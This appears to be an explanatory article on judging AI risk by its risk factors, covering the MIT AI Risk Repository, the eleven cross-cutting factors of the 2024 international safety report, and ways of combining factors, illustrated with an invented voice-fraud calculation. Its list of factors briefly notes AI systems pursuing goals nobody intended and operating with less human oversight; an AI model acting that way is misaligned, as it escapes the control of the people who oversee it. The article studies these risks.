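# Assessing AI Risk Across an Ecosystem by Its Risk Factors

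## What a risk factor is, and how it differs from a harm

Risk-factor assessment is a way of judging the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) by tracking the conditions that make harm more likely or more severe. These conditions include what AI models can do, how widely people use them and for what, how developers release them, and who has them. Assessors weigh these conditions against existing safeguards and society's ability to absorb damage and recover. The term "risk factor" comes from medicine, where doctors monitor blood pressure and smoking long before a patient has a heart attack. A more familiar approach to AI risk is to list the harms AI could cause. Risk-factor assessment is an alternative to such lists, but it also partly depends on them.

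Fraud illustrates the difference between a risk factor and a harm. The AI Risk Repository, a public database that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintain, has a category for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) defines this category as the use of AI to gain a personal advantage through cheating, blackmail, impersonation and the like. It also gives a rough account of how the danger comes about. The literature attributes 79% of the risks in this category to humans, and presents 81% as intentional and 93% as occurring after the model is deployed.

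Someone who assesses risk factors instead starts by asking how well current models can imitate a particular person's voice and how much an hour of imitation costs. They also ask whether anyone can download such a model or must use it through a company that watches for abuse, and how many people already have such a tool. The answers don't describe a fraud, but together they indicate whether fraud is likely to grow. The same answers are relevant to political disinformation and to computer break-ins that begin with a phone call to a help desk.

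### Harm, hazard, exposure and the rest

In everyday speech, people use "risk" for nearly all of these things, so the terms need defining. A harm is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment, such as the emptied bank account in the fraud case. Risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) takes this definition from the European Union's AI Act. Under it, a frequent small loss and a rare ruinous one can be the same risk.

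A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a model that can clone a voice from a short recording. Exposure is the people, organisations and systems that the hazard can reach, here almost everyone with a telephone and a bank account. Vulnerability is how easily the hazard harms those it reaches. A customer whose bank rings back before releasing a large transfer is exposed to voice fraud but not very vulnerable to it.

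A risk factor is a condition that raises the likelihood or severity of one or more harms without being a harm itself. For example, the falling price of voice cloning is a risk factor for fraud. Nobody loses money just because cloning is cheap, but the lower price lets a fraudster target a thousand people instead of ten. The line between a hazard and a risk factor is not sharp. One model's skill at imitation is a hazard, while the general level of that skill among the models available to fraudsters is better treated as a risk factor.

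Not all authors in this field use these terms the same way. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* divides vulnerability into exposure, meaning how far an actor's people, operations and assets interact with or depend on AI, and sensitivity, meaning how badly the hazard would harm the actor if it occurred. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates personal exposure, where someone chooses to use an AI tool, from ambient exposure, where an algorithm curates what people see or an institution relies on AI to make decisions about them. Counting users therefore misses people who have only ambient exposure.

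### What a list of risks does well

The Repository is the most careful version of the list approach, and Slattery and colleagues, who built it, are frank about its limits. In April 2024 they searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, and seven preprint servers for documents that propose a classification of AI risks. The search found more than 17,000 documents. Two team members screened these using software that learns from the screener's choices and shows the most likely candidates first. The team then followed citations and asked experts what they had missed. The first version drew on 43 documents.

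The team copied the risks from each document as the original authors presented them, with page numbers, and then sorted them using two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy classifies each risk by whether a human or an AI system causes it, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains, such as fraud. The team built each taxonomy by testing an existing classification on a sample of risks and changing it where the risks did not fit.

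The database has since grown. *Repository Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2025) records the addition of 13 source documents in December 2024, nine in April 2025 and nine in December 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026) gives the total as 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

The obvious gain is coverage. When Slattery and colleagues compared 65 source documents, the average one mentioned eight of the 24 subdomains and the broadest mentioned 19. Only 5% discussed risks from many AI systems interacting. A company using one typical document as its list would miss two thirds of the subdomains. Gipiškis and colleagues similarly note that the hard part of early safety engineering work is making sure nobody forgets a danger. A checklist makes this less likely, though no checklist is complete.

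Lists also make it possible to ask who gets hurt and who should act. Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the 24 subdomains in a Delphi study, in which panellists rate anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their ratings. Over three rounds in late 2025, the panel judged AI users and the affected public the most vulnerable, and rated finance and insurance highly vulnerable to fraud. It assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Lists have an advantage here because a risk factor reading alone, such as evidence that voice cloning has become cheaper, does not show who could be hurt or who should act.

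Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the entries in their database don't include likelihood or impact. Saeri and colleagues asked their expert panel to estimate both. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments add no new AI-specific mitigations. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The researchers caution that these figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies, and that small changes in the severity scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

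### Where lists and factors get mixed up

Some of the Repository's headings overlap, as they do in any large classification. Saeri and colleagues point out that an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon fits equally well under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". The coders put each risk under whichever heading seemed most relevant.

A deeper difficulty is that several headings name risk factors rather than harms. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* defines "competitive dynamics" as a race among developers or states that increases "the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems", which closely matches the definition of a risk factor. "Governance failure" and "lack of transparency or interpretability" are also risk factors, and "dangerous capabilities" mostly is too. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge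 that their database does not separate instrumental risks, such as a poorly trained system, from terminal ones, in which AI actually causes harm.

Mixing risk factors with harms matters once someone ranks the entries. In the Delphi study, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics share the highest mean severity, 3.49 on a five-point scale, and the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of catastrophic harm. But a race between companies can kill people only through something else, such as a weapon, a cyberattack or a system failure, and each of those has its own row. The ranking therefore compares a cause with its own effects. A policymaker could reasonably read the result as strong expert support for watching competition closely, but it would be a mistake to add it to the other entries as a separate quantity of harm.

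Risk factors appear only patchily in the Repository because Slattery and colleagues wanted specific risks and excluded documents that discuss sources of risk at a high level of abstraction. Factors got in where a source document happened to list them as risks. Other cataloguers separate risk factors from harms. According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the taxonomy of AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, has one category for risk factors and another for harms.

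### The eleven factors of 2024

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, was an early official attempt to treat risk factors separately from risks. Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, which 75 experts produced, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks, and defines risk factors as "conditions that increase the likelihood and/or impact of risks occurring". This wording is slightly loose because a risk already includes a likelihood and an impact, so "harms" would make better sense than "risks".

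The group described eleven factors as cross-cutting, because each contributes to several dangers at once. Seven were technical:

- General-purpose systems have so many uses that nobody can test them in all of them.
- Developers understand very little of how their models work inside.
- Systems can act on goals that nobody intended, despite testing.
- A faulty system can reach huge numbers of users quickly, so the harm can be fast and global.
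- Methods for assessing risk are immature, and they demand much time and expertise.
- Developers cannot prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in every circumstance.
- Some developers are building systems that act more autonomously, with less human oversight.

The other four were societal. Developers who compete for market share may have little incentive to spend on safety. Regulators struggle to keep pace with the market. The opacity of AI systems makes legal liability hard to settle. And it is very difficult to track how models are trained, deployed and used.

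The factors on the list are not equally useful to measure. Autonomy varies from year to year. In 2024 the group judged AI agents unreliable at tasks with many steps, but noted that accuracy on two hard benchmarks had risen 2.2-fold and 7.1-fold over strong baselines within a few months. That judgement of reliability is now well out of date, and autonomy is worth tracking because such judgements can go out of date. Breadth of use may raise the risk of many harms, but every general-purpose model has it by definition, so it barely distinguishes one such model from another. The group offered no scale for any of the eleven factors and no rule for combining them, and it considered methods in the field too immature for good quantitative analysis.

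### Where the idea comes from

Medical researchers faced these problems earlier. William Kannel, a director of the Framingham Heart Study, coined the term "risk factor", which first appeared in print in 1961. The study has followed residents of one Massachusetts town since 1948. It led to a score that estimates a healthy person's chance of developing heart disease within ten years from age, sex, smoking, blood pressure, blood lipids and diabetes. The score has been very successful, partly because these factors are all cheap to measure.

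But a good predictor need not be a cause. Schooling and Jones (2018), in *Clarifying questions about “risk factors”*, give the example of yellow fingers, which are associated with lung cancer because smoking causes both. Cleaning the fingers would not prevent the cancer. Similarly, high-density lipoprotein, or “good cholesterol”, predicts heart disease, and researchers long believed that treatment should change it. After more than 35 years of work and the failure of a whole class of drugs, they concluded that it was a predictor and not a cause. Conversely, a cause can go unnoticed when everyone in a community shares it, because it then does not predict who falls ill. The breadth of uses of general-purpose AI may be a factor of this kind.

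The term "risk factor" can still mean either a cause or a mere association. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* (Reinhammar and Waernbaum, 2025) reviewed 66 observational studies from leading medical journals and their sister titles. Of these, 59 used the term in the text, and some authors treated the factors as causes although the journals discourage causal language in such studies. *Failure to define low back pain as a disease or an episode*, a systematic review, uses the term more strictly, reserving it for things with a causal link to the outcome and using "risk marker" for mere associations.

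The same distinction applies to AI. Suppose fraud were highest in countries where many people pay for AI subscriptions. Subscriptions might be helping the fraudsters, or they might only indicate a rich population that banks online, which fraudsters would target anyway. The number of subscriptions could be a useful warning sign in either case, but it would give no reason to restrict subscriptions in the second. A risk factor is defined as a condition that *raises* the likelihood or severity of harm, so calling something a risk factor is a causal claim. Much of what we can measure about AI only indicates such a condition, and we need separate evidence to show causation.

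Engineers have a similar concept, the "risk source", which risk-management standards define as an element that, alone or in combination, has the potential to give rise to risk. Gipiškis and colleagues note that other standards use "hazard" for essentially the same thing. They place risk sources before harms in the causal chain and include failures of people and procedures, such as a training dataset too large to filter properly or missing documentation when organisations share data. A safeguard that fails can also be a risk source. The concept is broader than a risk factor because it also covers things that can do damage on their own. European regulators have since included a list of risk sources in their guidance for general-purpose models.

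In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord applies the idea to existential catastrophes, such as human extinction. He calls anything that increases the probability of such a catastrophe an existential risk factor, and anything that decreases it an existential security factor. One of his main examples is war between great powers. No past war came near to ending humanity, but the prospect of a great-power war can hinder cooperation on pandemics or new technologies and push states to build dangerous weapons in haste. A list of possible catastrophes might include war as a minor entry without showing that it makes the others more likely.

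Ord's two terms, risk factor and security factor, distinguish factors that raise risk from those that lower it, but it is not always obvious which a given factor does. International tension, for example, might also spur defensive technology. According to Bengio, openly releasing a model lets many more practitioners find and repair its faults, but nobody can then withdraw it from those who mean to misuse it. Whether openness counts as a risk factor or a security factor therefore depends on the harm in question.

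### The case for tracking factors

Much of the argument for assessing risk factors is that it saves work. If cheap, convincing imitation contributes to fraud, disinformation and break-ins, then one good measurement of it informs the assessment of all three, and one effective countermeasure helps with all three. A list of harms doesn't naturally show this connection, because each harm is a separate entry, perhaps with a different organisation responsible for it. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their database does not convey how risks interact.

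Timing is the stronger consideration, in my view of the evidence's weight the decisive one, because harms become countable only after they have happened.

 

The AI Incident Database is a public record of more than 3,000 cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. For a danger that has not yet materialised, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, counting incidents would reveal the risk too late to prevent the first attack. Evaluators can instead test a model's ability to help with such an attack beforehand.

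Even where incidents are plentiful, their number is hard to interpret. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a raw count combines how readily people notice and report incidents, how much AI is used, and how often harm occurs per unit of use. Suppose that in one year use triples, the chance of harm per use halves, and each harm becomes twice as likely to be recorded. The count then triples (3 × ½ × 2 = 3), although actual harm has risen by half and each use has become safer. Without separate data on use and reporting, nobody could distinguish this from a year in which the technology became three times as dangerous.

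If assessors measure risk factors the same way each time, they can compare results across years. A Delphi panel could also meet every year, but its results would track opinion, which can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Measurements can also become unreliable. Google Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from internet searches, became inaccurate, possibly because the relation between search terms and illness had shifted, and doctors often have to recalibrate the Framingham score for new populations. An AI indicator can fail in the same way when the models or their users change. Some harms also arise from conditions that nobody is tracking. A list of harms remains the best protection against missing them, so a sensible assessor keeps one and uses it to check which harms each factor affects.

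### From one model to an ecosystem

Most AI testing covers one model, and most safety policies cover one company. An AI ecosystem includes all the models, developers, distributors, deployers, users and affected people in a country, a sector or the world. Assessing risk across the whole ecosystem changes the conclusions, sometimes drastically.

In the fraud case, a developer might find that criminals are using its voice model, add strict checks and see abuse of the model fall to almost nothing. Its own assessment would rightly improve, but the public would be no safer if the criminals had moved to a model that anyone can download. A new model may also look alarming in a laboratory test yet add little danger because existing tools already do the same job. Bengio therefore ties the danger of malicious use to marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond other available models and technologies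 such as internet search. Assessing marginal risk requires examining those alternatives as well as the model.

Some risk factors arise only across several models or companies. Competitive pressure, for example, exists between developers. Dependence on a common supplier is another such factor. If several banks rely on the same model, they may make similar decisions at the same moment and destabilise a market, even though each bank's use looks prudent in a separate audit. The speed at which a system spreads also matters. ChatGPT passed 100 million users within two months of its launch, so a fault that would have stayed local in most software could reach as many people as live in a large country.

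The drawback of the wider view is that nobody has complete data. A developer can test its own model as often as it likes, but no institution sees every deployment, and the difficulty of tracking use was itself one of the eleven factors of 2024. Assessors therefore rely on proxies, which are indirect indicators of what they cannot observe. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) borrows methods from disease surveillance to separate a steady background of incidents from sudden surges, and uses proxies to adjust for the amount of AI in use. The paper acknowledges that these proxies are imperfect, because a deployment may be global while information about it varies from place to place.

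## How separate factors are combined into an estimate of risk

Someone who has measured several risk factors still has to work out the overall risk. If fraudsters have better tools but banks have become more careful, the public could be in more danger or less. Determining which requires a rule for combining the factors. Approaches to AI risk range from using no rule at all to building full probability models. A stricter rule gives a more definite answer but requires the assessor to assume more.

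To compare the rules, suppose that a country has 2,000 telephone fraudsters. Each makes 500 attempts a year, 0.2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $5,000. Then voice-cloning tools improve. A year later there are 2,500 fraudsters, each making 2,000 attempts a year, and 0.3% of attempts succeed. The loss per success is still $5,000.

### Dashboards

The loosest method is a dashboard, which shows indicators side by side and leaves readers to combine them in their heads. Each indicator keeps its own units, perhaps with an arrow or a colour for the direction of change. A dashboard can include anything measurable, even things with no common unit, such as the price of cloning a voice and the share of banks that ring customers back. In the fraud case, it would show four numbers, three of them rising.

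A dashboard assumes almost nothing about how the factors relate, which is an advantage when nobody knows. A bad indicator also doesn't distort the others. But the four numbers don't show whether losses have doubled or grown tenfold. When some indicators improve and others get worse, two readers can draw opposite conclusions from the same display without either having to give a reason. Colour codes don't help much. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises maps of high, medium and low risk because they rely heavily on subjective interpretation and are too coarse to track small shifts in what AI can do.

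*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that a capability may cause no concern alone but a good deal alongside another. For instance, persuasive scripts and cloned voices might each look tolerable, but a system that produces both could run an entire fraudulent call. Dashboards make such combinations easy to miss because they encourage people to check each measure against its own limit.

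### Composite indices

A composite index turns the indicators into scores and merges the scores into one number. INFORM, an index that compares countries by their risk of humanitarian crisis, is a well-developed example from outside AI. It has three dimensions:

- Hazard and exposure covers natural and human-made hazards and the chance that they physically reach people.
- Vulnerability covers the economic, political and social characteristics that make a population fragile whatever the hazard.
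- Lack of coping capacity covers weaknesses in institutions and in the infrastructure for emergency response and recovery.

The formula is:

Risk = (hazard and exposure)^(1/3) × (vulnerability)^(1/3) × (lack of coping capacity)^(1/3)

The index is the geometric mean of the three scores, which is the cube root of their product. If a country scores 8, 2 and 5 out of 10, the product is 80 and the index is 4.3, while the ordinary average would be 5. One low score pulls a geometric mean down further than an ordinary average, and a zero in any dimension makes the index zero.

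INFORM's developers justify the zero with the example of tropical cyclones. If no cyclone can occur, or nobody lives in its path, there is no risk. That seems right for hazard and exposure, but it is harder to accept for coping capacity, since even an ideal rescue service would reach some people too late. The rule is easier to defend for humanitarian crises, which a well-prepared country may avoid altogether, than for individual harms. An AI index that used the same formula would need its own justification, because fraud would still occur in a country that reimbursed every victim.

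Giving the three dimensions equal exponents is another assumption. It makes them equally important, so doubling any one score raises the index by 26%. Each dimension is the geometric mean of two categories, such as institutions and infrastructure, so doubling one category raises the index by only 12%. In the fraud case, by contrast, doubling the number of attempts doubles the losses. An index score therefore has no unit, and a country at 6 isn't in twice the danger of a country at 3. The score is useful for ranking countries, though a different averaging rule can change the ranking.

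Anyone building such an index must also put each weakness under only one heading, to avoid counting it twice. INFORM puts physical vulnerability, such as houses that cannot withstand high winds, under hazard and exposure because it depends on the hazard. It puts poverty under vulnerability because poverty makes almost any disaster worse. An AI index would need a similar division. A bank that releases large transfers without a check is vulnerable to voice fraud in particular, whereas poor schooling leaves people open to many kinds of harm.

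The method also needs good data. INFORM's developers look for indicators that are reliable, open, consistent over time and available worldwide, but they concede that existing data can never describe some components. They invited the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to audit the data and the statistics. Few current measures of AI use or misuse would meet INFORM's standards for indicators.

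### Determinants and drivers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, often describes risk as the outcome of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Later climate researchers added response, the measures already in place against the risk. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) applied this scheme to the European Union's draft AI Act, which sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk, mainly by their area of use. Novelli and colleagues objected that a system would stay in the same category however much the circumstances of its use differed.

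In this scheme, hazard, exposure, vulnerability and response are the determinants of risk, and the things that make up each determinant are its drivers. Unlike an index, the scheme focuses on how drivers interact. Some drivers, such as coding mistakes and lax supervision, may arise separately and simply add to the overall risk. Others compound, which means they have a distinct effect when combined, as with unrepresentative data and a model that has fitted its training data too closely. Drivers can also cascade, as when a model's opacity makes its behaviour unpredictable, which makes it hard to manage.

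The main example is software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The hazard drivers include opacity and poor training data. Defendants are exposed, and so are legal principles such as the right to a defence. Ethnicity and poverty make some defendants more vulnerable, as does a judge who doesn't understand the software. The response might include a rule against using postcodes, which can stand in for ethnic background. If the data is poor and the software opaque, it may overestimate reoffending in one group for years without anyone seeing why. If the software were transparent, someone would be more likely to spot and correct the bad data. An index would add the same few points for opacity whether the data was good or bad, whereas this scheme shows that opacity does the most damage when the data is bad.

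The scheme is much weaker at producing numbers. The assessor uses the hazard and response drivers to judge how likely the harm is, and the hazard, exposure and vulnerability drivers to judge how severe it would be. A grid with five levels of each then gives one of the Act's four risk categories. But the scheme has no rule for how far two compounding drivers should raise the likelihood, so the assessor has to judge that. The grid also handles rare disasters poorly, because it rates any major harm with a likelihood below 20% as "limited" risk, whether the chance is one in six or one in a million. Novelli and colleagues accept that someone else might fill in the cells differently.

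Novelli and colleagues also check whether the resulting category is proportionate. They divide the damage that the category's restrictions do to one value, such as public safety, by the importance of protecting a competing value, such as the principle that courts punish only the culpable. Before dividing, they multiply each score by a weight for how important that value is in general. For the reoffending software, the calculation is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4) = 4, the top of the range of 1 to 4 that they treat as acceptable. Lowering either score in the denominator from 4 to 2 gives 8, and the category would need revising. The test makes the trade-off explicit, but changing a single debatable score can reverse the result.

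### Multiplying the factors

The fraud case allows a stricter rule because its factors fit together arithmetically. Fraudsters times attempts per fraudster gives total attempts, the success rate turns attempts into successful frauds, and the loss per success turns those into dollars:

2,000 × 500 × 0.2% × $5,000 = $10 million a year

With the improved voice tools, the same calculation gives:

2,500 × 2,000 × 0.3% × $5,000 = $75 million a year

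Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a framework for estimating cyber risk, similarly breaks risk into the frequency of threat events, vulnerability and the size of the loss (Jackson, Raman et al., *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, 2026). In the fraud case, these would be one million attempts a year, 0.2% and $5,000. FAIR uses "vulnerability" to mean the chance that an attempt succeeds, which is narrower than its meaning in INFORM.

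Analysts who use FAIR give each factor a range of possible values with probabilities attached. They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. They use the resulting spread of losses to estimate the chance of losing more than, say, $100 million.

Jackson and colleagues note that FAIR and similar frameworks were designed for human attackers whose methods change slowly. Murray and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, built scenario models that account for AI. Their models of deliberate misuse have the same four factors as the fraud case: the number of actors, attempts per actor, the probability of success and the damage. Each model covers one kind of attacker, target and method. Existing classifications of cyberattacks gave 560 such combinations, too many to model, so the researchers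 selected the most plausible and important.

They also break the probability of success into steps. In the fraud case, suppose that 20% of people called stay on the line, 5% of those believe the caller, and the bank lets through 20% of the transfers that follow. Multiplying these gives the original 0.2%. If a better imitation raises belief from 5% to 7.5%, success rises to 0.3%, and the model shows that AI makes the difference at that step. However, Murray and colleagues warn that with smaller steps, experts may picture different attacks when estimating each one, so that their combined figures describe no attack that could happen.

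The researchers estimate the values with AI in two stages. They first estimate every factor for attackers who make little or no use of AI. They then ask experts what each factor would become if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty in a benchmark, which is a standard set of test problems. To check the first stage, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and the reviewer objected to all three.

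*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Access to the best AI of October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of them. Much stronger models have appeared since. The figures are also less reliable than they look, because nine human experts estimated the effects of AI for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on smaller firms. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates for the rest.

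Where the researchers could compare estimates, the language models' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The models' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplication makes such gaps much larger. If three factors are each 70% too low, their product is less than 3% of what it should be. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the language models'. Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

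AI capability is separate from the four factors and adds to losses only by changing one or more of them. Jackson and colleagues call capabilities in general "risk sources, not risks in themselves". A model with a higher benchmark score may change all four factors or none, depending on who has it and how well the targets defend themselves. Many AI companies' safety policies nevertheless base their limits on capabilities alone.

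### Which factor contributes what

Losses in the fraud case rose 7.5-fold because attempts per fraudster rose 4-fold, the success rate 1.5-fold and the number of fraudsters 1.25-fold. Changing one factor at a time accounts for only $37.5 million of the $65 million increase: $30 million from attempts, $5 million from the success rate and $2.5 million from the number of fraudsters. The other $27.5 million appears only when several factors rise together, since the additional fraudsters also make more attempts and succeed more often.

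A factor's contribution also depends on the order in which the factors change. If attempts change last, they add $56.25 million instead of $30 million. Shapley values, a method from game theory, remove this dependence by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order. Murray and colleagues apply them to the logarithm of the risk. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters, and each factor's share is the logarithm of its own multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier.

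| Factor | Before | With better voice tools | Multiplier | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudsters | 2,000 | 2,500 | 1.25 | 11% |
| Attempts per fraudster | 500 | 2,000 | 4 | 69% |
| Success rate | 0.2% | 0.3% | 1.5 | 20% |
| Loss per success | $5,000 | $5,000 | 1 | 0% |
| Total loss | $10 million | $75 million | 7.5 | 100% |

The large share for attempts comes from the invented numbers, so it isn't evidence of what is typical. Across the nine cyberattack models, no single factor was consistently the largest contributor, and attempts per attacker never was in any of them. Language models made most of the estimates, and the rationale in their outputs was that attackers who try more often risk detection by the police and run short of infrastructure. Telephone fraud may be different, because software can place calls very cheaply.

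### When the factors depend on each other

If the success rate is all successes divided by all attempts, multiplying the factors for a past year gives that year's total by definition. The product can be wrong when the factors come from separate sources, or when someone changes one factor and assumes the others will stay the same.

Suppose one survey finds an average of 2,000 attempts per fraudster and another finds an average success rate of 0.3% per fraudster. Both averages could be accurate, and multiplying them could still give a badly wrong estimate of the loss. Perhaps 500 of the 2,500 fraudsters run automated operations, with 8,000 attempts each and a success rate of 0.7%, while the other 2,000 make 500 attempts each and succeed 0.2% of the time. The averages are still 2,000 and 0.3%, but the true loss is $150 million instead of $75 million because the fraudsters who make the most attempts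 also have the highest success rate.

The error can also go the other way. If the 500 heavy callers are careless and succeed only 0.1% of the time, and the others succeed 0.35% of the time, both averages again stay the same, but the loss is $37.5 million. An analyst who has both averages right but doesn't know how skill and volume are related could overestimate or underestimate the loss by a factor of two.

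A different problem arises when one factor causes another. Higher success makes fraud more profitable and may draw in new fraudsters. If that is why the extra 500 appeared, the rise in success accounts for their share of the increase as well as its own, or 31% instead of 20%. A defence that lowered success would then also drive some fraudsters away. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models leave out this effect of the probability of success on the number of actors.

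Dependence matters most for extreme outcomes. Suppose three factors each have a one-in-ten chance of being very high. If they are independent, the chance that all three are very high is one in a thousand, but if they all depend on whether criminals obtain a certain model, it could be as high as one in ten. A Monte Carlo simulation doesn't remove this problem, because its draws follow whatever pattern of dependence the analyst has chosen, as *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) makes clear.

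Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that risk factors are independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from detection. Accounting for these relationships is difficult in practice because each pair of factors that might be related needs evidence, which may not exist. Five factors have ten such pairs, and ten factors have 45.

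### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network represents such dependence without requiring an estimate for every pair of variables. It is a diagram in which each node stands for a variable, such as the success rate, with a set of possible states. An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. The modeller supplies probabilities for each node with no incoming arrows. For every other node, the modeller supplies a table of its probabilities under each combination of states of the nodes that point to it. A missing arrow between two nodes means the modeller is claiming that neither directly influences the other.

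In the fraud case, suppose there is a 50% chance that someone releases a powerful voice-cloning model next year that anyone can download. The release would raise all three factors together and bring losses to $75 million; without it, losses would stay at $10 million. A network with arrows from the release to all three factors gives a 50% chance of the $75 million loss and an expected loss of $42.5 million. An analyst who treated the three rises as independent, each with a 50% chance, would get a fairly close expected loss of about $35 million, but would put the chance of a $75 million loss at only 12.5%, a quarter of the true figure.

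Networks are also easy to update with new evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that the release has happened. The probability that police reports show a jump in attempted fraud is 80% if it has and 20% if it hasn't. If the reports show a jump, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a release to 80%. The estimated success rate then rises too, even though nobody has measured it. An analyst can also fix an outcome, such as a very large loss, and work backwards to its most likely causes.

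*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* proposes using such networks to judge whether AI-enabled attacks pose more risk than society should tolerate. The final node might have states from "low" to "intolerable". The paper sketches the approach for phishing. One node is the growth in the number of attacks, which could depend on the availability of AI tools and on how well filters detect phishing.

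The available evidence would cover only parts of such a network. In one experiment that the paper cites, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that an automated system had researched and written, compared with about the same share for messages by human experts and 12% for traditional messages. This helps estimate how likely an attack is to succeed, although a click doesn't necessarily lead to a loss. An industry group counted 1.13 million phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 275,000 in the same quarter of 2020, but the count doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes.

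Modellers use expert opinion where data are lacking, and can weight it as if it were a number of observed cases. If an expert puts a success rate at 10% and the modeller counts that opinion as 20 cases, then data showing four successes in 80 attempts would lower the estimate to 6%. The choice of weight is also a judgement, and it largely determines the result when there is little data.

The method also has structural limits. A node's table doubles in length with each added yes-or-no parent, from eight rows with three parents to 1,024 with ten. The arrows in a standard network cannot form a circle, so they cannot directly represent feedback. For example, successful fraud attracts more fraudsters, but more fraud makes banks more careful, and that makes fraud less successful. A modeller can represent this with separate nodes for each month or year, but then has many more probabilities to estimate.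 A network's most important output, its estimate of the risk of catastrophe, is hard to test because nobody has data on catastrophes that haven't happened.

### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Probabilistic risk assessment comes from the nuclear and aerospace industries. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was the first to apply it to a complex system on a large scale. Engineers drew fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, and event trees, which work forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences. They then assigned a probability to each failure and calculated the chance of the accident.

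*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer directly to AI. A power grid has generators, transformers and breakers with known failure rates, whereas a neural network doesn't divide into parts that fail separately. An AI system may also fail in ways its designers never considered. The paper compares assessing an AI system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

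Their framework therefore starts from what they call aspects of the system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains, and its affordances, meaning what its setting allows it to do, such as use the internet. Assessors systematically consider what hazards each aspect could create. They then trace pathways from the aspects to harms in society, and from harms back to aspects. For each pathway, they record their evidence and assumptions and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. A workbook gathers the estimates into a report card with overall risk levels.

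According to Murray and colleagues, the framework's suggested formula for likelihood multiplies three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone misuses it. For example, probabilities of 90%, 50% and 2% give a likelihood of 0.9%. The steps don't have to be independent, because the second and third probabilities each take the previous step as given. Independence matters only when assessors combine several pathways.

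The assessors report risk in broad bands, each spanning roughly a factor of ten, rather than as an exact figure such as 0.9%, because there is no record of past failures from which to calculate anything finer. If 0.9% falls in a band from 0.1% to 1%, then halving the estimate of misuse leaves the result in the same band, so small disagreements often don't affect it. The bands still distinguish a one-in-a-thousand disaster from a one-in-ten disaster, which the grid of Novelli and colleagues does not. The framework therefore has strict requirements for coverage and documentation but deliberately allows approximate numbers.

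The breadth of Wisakanto and colleagues' approach addresses a weakness of scenario models. Murray and colleagues admit that their method of choosing scenarios favours attacks that were common in the past, so they could miss a new kind of attack. But they object that Wisakanto and colleagues' approach can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Both points seem fair. A team with a month can examine a few pathways in depth or many superficially, and the better choice depends on whether it worries more about known dangers or overlooked ones.

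### Scenario models or networks

The most direct comparison of methods comes from a workshop of 22 experts, which Jackson and colleagues wrote up in 2026. The write-up compares the scenario models with the proposal to use Bayesian networks for risk thresholds. The people who led both proposals also helped lead the write-up, so they know the methods well but are not neutral about whether such modelling is worthwhile.

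As described, a scenario model follows one kind of attack in detail and estimates the yearly damage. It can show which step is the bottleneck, and so where a defence would help most. The proposed network covers a wider system, including defences, and estimates the probability that the overall danger has crossed a limit. It suits a regulator deciding whether to order an audit or pause a release, but it doesn't follow each attack step by step.

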